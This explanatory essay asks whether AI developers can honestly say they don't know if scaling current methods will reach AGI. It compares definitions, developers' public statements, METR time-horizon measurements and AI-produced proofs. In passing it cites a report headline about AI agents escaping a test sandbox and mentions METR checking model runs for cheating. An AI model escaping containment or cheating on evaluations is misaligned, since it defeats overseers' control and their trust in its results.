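# Whether AI Developers Can Defensibly Say "We Don't Know" About Reaching General Intelligence by Scaling

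## What exactly is a developer saying when it says "we don't know"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the developers trying to build it. Much of their recent progress has come from scaling, which means improving a system by giving it more computation, data or time to answer, or by making the model larger, without a new kind of method. The sufficiency question is whether scaling today's methods is enough to reach AGI without another fundamental breakthrough. Some researchers confidently answer yes, others confidently answer no, and some developers say publicly that they don't know. The meaning of "we don't know" depends on what the developer means by AGI, by scaling and by not knowing.

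### How developers build current systems

Work on a model starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict each next word in a vast body of text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president interviewed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), argues that next-word prediction is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Scaling pretraining means using more parameters, more text and more chips. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came out of its largest training run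 to that date, on more than 100,000 specialised processors at a site in Texas.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The pretrained model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, a checker scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model now learns from more than imitating text, but the developer needs tasks that can be scored. Scaling here means more tasks, more attempts at each and longer training.

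Using extra computation when a model answers a question does not change its parameters. The model either writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, or produces many candidate answers and a selection step picks one. A developer scales this by allowing more steps or more candidates, and the extra computation is repeated for every question.

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it memory, tools, supervision or repeated attempts. A model with a scaffold can search the web, run code it has written, keep notes between sessions or pass parts of a job to other copies of itself. Scaling up a scaffold means adding more tools, longer notes and more copies.

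This recipe has changed quickly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, splits the period since 2019 into four stages, and long chains of reasoning and answering-time computation define only the last, which began in September 2024. A researcher who doubted "current methods" in 2022 was therefore doubting a shorter list of methods. Krakauer also found that, across four standard tests, a single common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when most of the gains came from size, but 64% among models from September 2024 onward. The drop is weak evidence that answering-time computation lifts some abilities much more than others, because the second figure rests on only four models.

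### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify whether plumbing and nursing count, or whether "most" refers to hours, wages or kinds of job. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's chief executive kept the term but did not define it when he restated the company's mission in April 2026 (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

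Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets a far higher standard for AGI. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said that AGI would have to show every cognitive ability found in humans, "and I mean all". His examples were a new theory of physics on the level of general relativity, an entirely new genre of art, and the bodily control of elite athletes. Kantrowitz suggested that this describes superintelligence, and Hassabis replied that individual humans have done such things. That is true, but no one human has done all of them, so his standard is something like the combined abilities of the best humans.

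Hassabis's own researchers have published a scale that allows much more modest answers. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) separates generality (how many kinds of task a system can handle) from performance (how well it does them), and defines stages instead of a single threshold. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for general systems. "Emerging" systems roughly match unskilled humans. "Competent" systems perform at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform all humans. Systems from about 2024 were at the "Emerging" level.

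*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, changes the comparison group. It lists ten cognitive faculties, including learning, memory, attention and social cognition, and proposes testing systems against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system might beat the sample's median on all ten faculties, or it might reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Most disagreements about whether AGI has arrived could be about systems that fall between those two levels.

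The fourth definition comes from human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It splits cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, so that 100% means AGI, and leaves out physical skills. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. The researchers warn against relying on the total, because a system that scored 90% but had no such memory would have a kind of amnesia. They also distinguish their definition from economic ones, since it covers core abilities and not the specialised know-how that many jobs need, and they do not offer it as a predictor of automation.

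The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim met a performance-based definition but did not meet definitions based on DeepMind's levels, human psychological testing or the efficiency of learning new skills. The economic definition could not be applied without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another scorer might get different results, but the definitions disagree because "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions.

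Better test results have not settled the matter. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of adapting to unfamiliar problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. A researcher quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* would not agree, saying that no definition is stable enough to judge the claim by. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. On that view, scaling has already proved sufficient.

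### The four adjustable parts of the sufficiency question

A speaker can adjust what counts as current methods as well as the definition of AGI, and the first causes nearly as much trouble as the second. A narrow reading includes only pretraining, while a wider one adds reinforcement learning, computation used while answering, and scaffolds. Hassabis uses a still wider reading, telling Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation".

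Whether current methods suffice for AGI depends partly on what counts as a new invention, as two disputed cases show. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) argues that language models are necessary for AGI but also need a layer that checks whether a model's reasoning supports its answer, keeps a record of earlier commitments and decides when several cooperating models should settle on a conclusion or refuse to give one. Someone who accepts this argument can still say that current methods suffice if they regard the layer as a scaffold, but not if they regard it as a new invention. Memory raises the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might be a small add-on module whose parameters keep adjusting as the system gains experience. Such modules already exist, but whether making one work reliably over months would be a refinement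 or a breakthrough is partly a matter of labelling.

A developer can also bet on current methods without claiming that they are enough to reach AGI, though the two are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is based on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of raising AI capability for the foreseeable future. That assumption could hold for years even if the paradigm never leads to AGI.

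The amount of scaling is also ambiguous. "Enough computation" may mean any amount that physics permits, or only as much as investors will finance and power grids can supply. A person might think that a ten-thousandfold increase would produce general intelligence but that only a hundredfold increase will ever happen.

The last part is the deadline. Without one, no evidence can refute a yes, because the next increase in scale might always be the one that works. OpenAI's charter includes a judgement with a deadline. The company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

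Let P(D, M, S, T) be the probability that someone builds a system meeting definition D, using only methods M, with no more than scale S, by date T. Relaxing one of these conditions while holding the rest fixed can raise P or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, because every outcome that meets the stricter conditions also meets the looser ones. So nobody can coherently be less confident of success by a later date than by an earlier one. Not all definitions can be compared this way, because some are neither stricter nor looser than each other. For example, one system might do most paid work but fail the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, while another might pass those tests but lack the know-how for most jobs.

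Consider an invented example in which an engineer's beliefs stay fixed throughout one conversation. She thinks today's systems are already close to the "Competent" level. She gives even odds that existing techniques will supply durable memory by the end of 2030, but thinks pretraining alone almost certainly won't. She expects robots with an athlete's control and machines that match Einstein to take much longer.

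| Definition of AGI | Methods allowed | Scale allowed | Deadline | Her probability | Her short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | All four | What companies can finance | End of 2030 | 95% | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All four | What companies can finance | End of 2030 | 50% | Don't know |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Pretraining only | What companies can finance | End of 2030 | 3% | No |
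| Hendrycks and colleagues | All four | No limit | None | 90% | Yes |
| Hassabis's "all" | All four | What companies can finance | End of 2030 | 4% | No |

Her views are the same in every row. A journalist who asked her only "will scaling get us to AGI?" could get any of the three answers and quote her accurately.

### Four meanings of "we don't know"

Even when the question is fully specified, a developer that says "we don't know" may mean that it has no view. Perhaps nobody at the company has worked through the question, or its researchers think the evidence is too weak to support a probability. People in this position will usually refuse to bet on either side, even at generous odds.

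A developer that says "we don't know" could also mean that it puts the probability near one half, which is a definite belief. Someone with that belief should take a bet that pays $3 if scaling suffices and costs $1 if it doesn't, since the expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1. They should also take the reverse bet, which pays $3 if scaling doesn't suffice and costs $1 if it does. A developer whose probability is further from one half is uncertain too, but "probably" or "probably not" describes its belief better. Hassabis expressed uncertainty but still leaned one way when he told Kantrowitz that it "remains to be seen" whether scaling existing ideas will be enough, and then said that, if pushed, he would side with those who expect one or two more big innovations.

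"We don't know" may also mean that people within the company disagree. If half of the research staff put the chance at 90% and the other half at 10%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. An outsider would learn much more from "we disagree." Even a senior figure may speak only for themselves. Brockman, for example, gave his personal view on whether OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

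A company may also say "we don't know" when it has a forecast but prefers to keep it private for commercial, legal or political reasons. That answer is dishonest, though a listener can't tell it from real uncertainty. The company could honestly say "we don't discuss our forecasts" instead. Some replies avoid both statements. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from *The New Stack* quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

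Some expressions of doubt don't bear on whether scaling is enough to reach general intelligence. OpenAI's charter describes the timeline to AGI as uncertain, and Altman writes of "a very unpredictable future". Someone could say either of these things while being sure that scaling will work, or sure that it won't.

### Four tests of a defensible answer

A developer can defensibly say "we don't know" only if an informed person could look at the evidence and reasonably be unsure. Whether that is possible depends on the definition of general intelligence. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, nobody informed could reasonably be unsure, because systems that qualify already exist. Hassabis's definition leaves much more room for doubt.

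A developer's "we don't know" should also be informative, meaning that it rules something out. "About even odds by 2030, on the Hendrycks definition" rules out both a confident yes and a confident no, and later events can count against it. "Anything could happen" is uninformative because it is compatible with every result.

A statement is sincere if it matches what the speakers believe. A company whose staff are evenly split can sincerely say "we don't know" if it describes the split. But the same statement is insincere if the speakers privately forecast a 90% chance that scaling will reach general intelligence, even if other people could reasonably be in doubt. Outsiders seldom see beliefs directly, so they have to look for internal documents or remarks that the same people make to other audiences.

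A company's stated view is consistent with its conduct if someone who held that view would act as the company does. Heavy spending alone doesn't show that a company is pretending to be unsure. A 30% chance of a $100 billion return is worth $30 billion on average, so a company that doubts its methods can sensibly stake $10 billion on them. "We don't know" is much harder to reconcile with a plan that pays off only if scaling succeeds, when the company has no other line of research and no other way to cover its debts.

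## What have AI developers said about reaching AGI by scaling?

Leading figures at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all publicly discussed whether scaling leads to AGI, and their answers range from doubt to an unqualified yes. The cautious statements mostly appear in long documents written by researchers, while the confident ones come from interviews and product launches. Many of the best-known statements are predictions of when AGI will arrive and don't address whether scaling is enough to reach it.

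### Anthropic's "greater than 10%"

In *Core views on AI safety*, an essay for general readers posted on 8 March 2023, Anthropic based its forecast on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from the computation, data or parameters used. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company, and several of them had developed such laws in 2019. At the time, they thought five things might be "walls" for AI: handling images as well as text, logical reasoning, learning quickly, carrying skills from one task to another, and long-term memory. By 2023, AI had overcome several of these, and most people at Anthropic had become more convinced that progress would continue.

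Anthropic gave its estimate in a footnote. It put the increase in training computation between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, at about 250-fold, and guessed that another 50-fold increase separated GPT-3 from the best models of 2023. It expected roughly a 1,000-fold increase over the next five years, and many of its staff felt that a jump of that size "could result in human-level performance across most tasks". The company concluded that the evidence supported "a greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within a decade, or by 2033. The estimate ignores improvements in algorithms, so it comes unusually close to addressing whether scaling alone is sufficient.

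Anthropic also gave reasons to distrust its judgement. It wrote that people who say their own work may be one of the biggest developments in history have nearly always been wrong, "often laughably so", and that its staff might be biased because they build AI for a living. Its inference that more computation would lead to human-level ability rested on intuition, and its researchers disagreed most about this step. Anthropic said its whole picture of rapid progress and enormous effects "may be completely wrongheaded", though it tended to think the picture "more likely than not" to be right.

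Those two estimates are compatible because "more likely than not" applies to a broad picture with no fixed date, while "greater than 10%" applies to human-level AI within ten years. But a floor of 10% rules out very little, since someone who put the chance at either 11% or 95% could have signed that sentence.

### Google DeepMind's researchers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, is written for other specialists. It assumes that the current paradigm will stay dominant and identifies no "fundamental blockers that limit AI systems to human-level capabilities" under that paradigm, "broadly interpreted". This is weaker than saying that scaling will reach AGI, because an engineer can know of no obstacle to a plan and still doubt that it will work. "Broadly interpreted" also leaves room for ideas that a stricter reader would call breakthroughs.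 The plan is "highly uncertain" about timing but calls it "plausible" that powerful AI will exist by 2030.

Their uncertainty affected the plan. Because AGI might come soon, they concentrated on safety measures that a developer could quickly add to existing training methods, even though other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees. They also assumed that AI's abilities would not jump suddenly while computation and research effort rose gradually. That assumption would fail if AGI required a missing breakthrough that caused a sudden jump.

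In *From AGI to ASI*, a report Google DeepMind first released in June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues look mainly at what happens after AGI. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They treat scaling as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, alongside new paradigms, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research. They also discuss the path to AGI, and write that the likely architecture of a human-level system is "more concrete than ever (but not certain)".

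To project how far scaling might go, they multiply three yearly trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". If this continues to the end of the decade, effective compute will have grown about 1,000-fold. Unlike Anthropic's footnote, this calculation counts the invention of better algorithms as part of scaling, and it is the largest of the three factors.

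The researchers then write that it "may equally be the case" that progress under the current paradigm reaches its "natural" limits by the end of the decade. In ordinary English, that phrase introduces another possibility without implying a 50% chance, and the researchers give no probability. They distrust single forecasts because, when growth may be exponential or faster, small errors compound so quickly that an average prediction may be of little use to decision-makers. They recommend tracking a range of models and indicators instead.

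### Hassabis's answers and his moving dates

At an Axios summit in December 2025, Demis Hassabis said that scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety" of it. A month later, in a podcast recorded at Davos, he told Kantrowitz that the only debate in his mind was whether large models are "a key component or the only component". He rejected the view, which he attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that they are a dead end. He leaned towards thinking that one or two big innovations would also be needed, and expected them in areas such as continual learning after training, better memory, more efficient use of long inputs, and long-term planning. This is consistent with his December remarks, since he still considered it possible that scaling alone would be enough, though he thought it the less likely outcome.

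His forecasts have moved much closer since then. At Davos he expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, compared his later forecasts. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, and at Stanford's business school in June he said three to five years, give or take a year. By October he was telling *The Wall Street Journal* two to three years. Kanchwala's report quotes him in its headline, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In nine months, the near end of his range had moved from 2031 to 2028.

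Part of that shift may come from a change in how Hassabis defines AGI. In January he required the bodily control of an elite athlete as well as every human cognitive ability. 澎湃新闻 gives his October definition as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, without the physical requirement.

It is also unclear from the October date whether he has changed his mind about scaling. He may now think that larger versions of existing systems will be enough, or he may expect the missing innovations to arrive within three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) slightly supports the second reading, since it lists several technical limits that Google DeepMind still has to overcome. His April appearance on the venture capital podcast 20VC doesn't settle the question. The episode, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*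 (2026), was also titled "We Have Not Hit Scaling Laws", presumably meaning their limits, but scaling could go on improving models for years without producing AGI.

Hassabis's forecast and his own researchers' report give quite different impressions of what Google DeepMind believes. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as the "Competent" level of DeepMind's scale, which is far easier to reach than matching Einstein. They allow that even this may take longer than a few years, while Hassabis expects the harder target in two or three. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the researchers were listing a possibility and Hassabis was giving his best guess some months later.

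### Altman from 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman initially said that scaling would not be enough to reach AGI. In November 2023, he told an audience at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, that developers could still improve language models a lot but would need another breakthrough to reach AGI.

At a *New York Times* business conference in December 2024, Sam Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less", the journalist Alex Heath reported. In January 2025 Altman wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Knowing how to build AGI doesn't mean that scaling is sufficient, since OpenAI's method could have included unpublished inventions. The company was less confident about control. In its coverage of the post, TIME noted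 that OpenAI had earlier written that it doesn't know "how to reliably steer and control superhuman AI systems".

Altman gave the German newspaper *Die Welt* another date in September 2025, saying he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). This is a loose description of AGI, if he meant AGI at all, because chess programs have for decades done things that people cannot.

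Sam Altman gave his most direct answer since Cambridge in a *Forbes* profile in early 2026. He first said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and said that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", as quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. "I don't think we need a big one," he added. In 2023 he had spoken of a single breakthrough. Whether his newer answer means that scaling is enough depends on whether a medium-sized breakthrough is a new kind of method.

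Altman made bolder claims in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him telling the Relentless podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which technology improves too fast for people to follow. In an interview for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), published by *TIME* on 26 August, he said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that it would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). Unlike most of his earlier remarks, this forecast has a firm deadline, but outsiders might be unable to check it because the system would be internal and OpenAI would decide what to call it. Altman also admitted in the interview that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be on pretraining, which suggests that he still considers pretraining important.

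Sam Altman described AGI differently to different audiences within a few weeks. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that, at a preview of GPT-6 Astra for important customers, he predicted it would be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing". A few days before Astra's release, he said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and then "like an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes' *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026). These remarks could both be sincere if he bases his forecasts on OpenAI's own definition and is complaining that people's definitions conflict. In January, Kantrowitz had told Hassabis that Altman wished people would agree that AGI had already gone by. Hassabis also used the phrase "marketing term" in his reply, but to defend the concept, saying that AGI shouldn't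 become "a marketing term for commercial gain" and that it has always had a scientific definition.

### Brockman's yes and Chen's 80%

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said most clearly that scaling will lead to AGI. In an April 2026 podcast interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), he explained why the company had shut down its video generator to concentrate on its GPT models. He said that people had debated how far text models could go, and that OpenAI had "definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI".

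Brockman's yes covers a wide range of methods. By text models he meant the whole GPT line, which also handles speech and images. He said progress was "no longer just about the model" and also depended on the harness, or scaffold, and he expected OpenAI to do further scientific research along the way. When Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on this line, Brockman answered, "Absolutely, yes," and called the choice a bet. That doesn't necessarily contradict his confidence, since OpenAI could reach AGI with GPT models and still miss a faster route.

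Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, estimated in the August *TIME* article that the company was "80% of the way" to AGI. iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026) defines AGI essentially as OpenAI's charter does. Chen's figure describes progress toward AGI, not the probability of reaching it, and doesn't specify how progress is measured. He might have meant that OpenAI's models can already do 80% of the tasks that AGI must do, or that its researchers have solved 80% of the problems they can see. The remaining 20% could take six months or fifteen years, and it might or might not need a new method.

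Eight days after *TIME* published that estimate, Brockman claimed at the launch briefing for Astra that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he hedged heavily. In remarks quoted by Siegler, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". On whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

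In comments published within about a week of each other, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company had reached AGI, its chief research officer thought it was 80% of the way there, and its chief executive expected it to get there by the end of the year. These views can't all be right under a single definition of AGI, unless Brockman was counting progress that OpenAI had made after the other two spoke to *TIME*. More probably, each had a different threshold in mind.

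### Amodei's probabilities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives probabilities more readily than the others. He prefers the term "powerful AI", which in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) means roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. He wrote then that it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In a February 2025 statement about the Paris AI summit, he said that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would possibly exist by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. A year later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave such AI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and roughly even odds of arriving within one to three years.

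Those forecasts are slightly inconsistent. If AI of this kind was almost certain by 2030, it should be at least as likely by 2036, and 90% is a little low for "almost certain". Amodei may have become slightly less sure, or he may have chosen his words more loosely in the Paris statement, where no interviewer was asking him for a number.

In the podcast, he said he still held a view he had formed by 2017, that a few basic inputs such as computation, data and training time matter far more than clever new techniques. Combined with his 90% estimate, this suggests he thinks scaling will probably lead to AGI. That is a much stronger position than his company's 2023 estimate of "greater than 10%", though the two are compatible.

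### Which statements answer the sufficiency question

The table separates what each speaker said about timing from what the same speaker said about scaling.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | When AGI arrives | Whether scaling is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic | General readers | Over 10% by 2033 | Possibly, with computation alone |
| November 2023 | Altman | Students | No date | No |
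| January 2025 | Altman | Blog readers | No date | Unclear: OpenAI knows how to build it |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind researchers | Safety specialists | Plausible by 2030 | No fundamental obstacle known |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Podcast, Davos | Five to ten years | Open, leaning no |
| Early 2026 | Altman | *Forbes* | No date | Needs medium-sized breakthroughs |
| February 2026 | Amodei | Podcast | 90% within ten years | Probably |
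| April 2026 | Brockman | Podcast | No date | Yes, for GPT models |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind researchers | Research report | Perhaps longer than a few years | Open |
| August 2026 | Altman | *TIME* | By the end of 2026 | No answer |
| August 2026 | Chen | *TIME* | "80% of the way" | No answer |
| September 2026 | Brockman | Press briefing | Already here, in his view | Yes, if Astra uses only current methods |
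| October 2026 | Hassabis | *The Wall Street Journal* | Two to three years | No answer |

The predicted dates for AGI have drawn closer, and developers' statements from August 2026 onwards are mostly about timing. Their disagreement about scaling appears in statements from the first four months of 2026, and much of it concerns the size of the inventions still needed. Hassabis leaned towards needing one or two big ones, while Altman thought AGI would take many medium-sized ones and no big one. Neither said how to measure a breakthrough, though Hassabis gave a hint at Davos when he spoke of searching for entirely new architectures and cited the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, as a past success.

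Brockman considers such an invention much less important. He discussed continual learning in September 2026 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He cares whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the system stores memories in its parameters, or whether it is "a transformer or something else". He also said that technological progress looks like a smooth exponential from a distance and like a series of paradigm shifts up close. If a developer replaced the transformer in 2027 and the new system met everyone's definition of AGI, Hassabis could say that a breakthrough had been necessary, while Brockman could say that the existing line of work had reached AGI as he predicted.

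The same problem affects the claim that AGI has already arrived. If Astra is AGI and OpenAI built it by scaling known methods, scaling was enough. But when Stratechery asked about Astra's size and architecture, Brockman said OpenAI was not discussing them. Outsiders know from the record size of the training run that OpenAI scaled up, but they can't tell whether it also invented new methods.

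## Why do some expect current methods to be enough?

Outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI built Astra, but people who expect current methods to be enough can argue from public evidence. The strongest version of their case has four steps:

1. AI has become steadily more capable as developers have added computation.
2. Obstacles that researchers once called fundamental have fallen, while the basic recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning has stayed in place.
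3. AI now speeds up AI research.
4. So if an idea is still missing, people or AI systems will probably find it soon.

Not everyone relies on the same step. Amodei's view that computation and data matter far more than clever techniques falls under the first, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies mainly on the third.

### Tasks that take people days

A model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computation, but nobody can tell from that error which jobs the model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a more practical measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, found that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly 3.3-fold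 each year.

The procedure, which comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then gives an AI model a scaffold and runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

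p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half. If b is 1 and h is two hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

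In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best public models reached 27 hours, about three and a half working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them.

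The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's older tasks were too easy to separate the best models, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on them are unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, but decided in March that this was much too cautious. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

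In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent analyst writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) also tested how far the results depend on the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The analyst couldn't rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the trend itself.

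Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and thirty minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the older part of the trend more than the recent part, because the best models had passed 30 minutes before METR published its first paper on horizons.

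A more serious objection is that METR's tasks differ from most work. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. METR says that the completion times it reports for humans are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project, and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The agents' performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

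METR added some tasks that need judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. Its staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on tasks that need judgement too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff's verdict unless a design could meet METR's bar without being useful.

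People who expect scaling to work can reply that uneven performance doesn't mean progress will stall. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, so AI could be improving at messy work too, but from a lower level. One reason to doubt this is that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a checker can score millions of attempts. Nobody has a comparable checker for whether a research direction was worth choosing, and it may take years to find out.

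### Proofs that sceptics did not expect

In 2021, the AI researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, with two colleagues, likened language models to parrots that string words together without reference to meaning. If that description is right, larger models should produce more fluent text but shouldn't solve problems that have defeated experts for decades. Research mathematics is therefore a good test of whether they can do more than that, and AI passed it several times in the autumn of 2026.

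On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can do it unless a huge family of notoriously hard problems can also be solved quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

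OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication contradicted what many experts expected. The method students learn for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had cut the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers thought the true exponent was 2. In October OpenAI published a faster method, which outside researchers have since proved independently, and on 24 November it released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). A system that only repeated the views in its training data would more likely have argued for 2.

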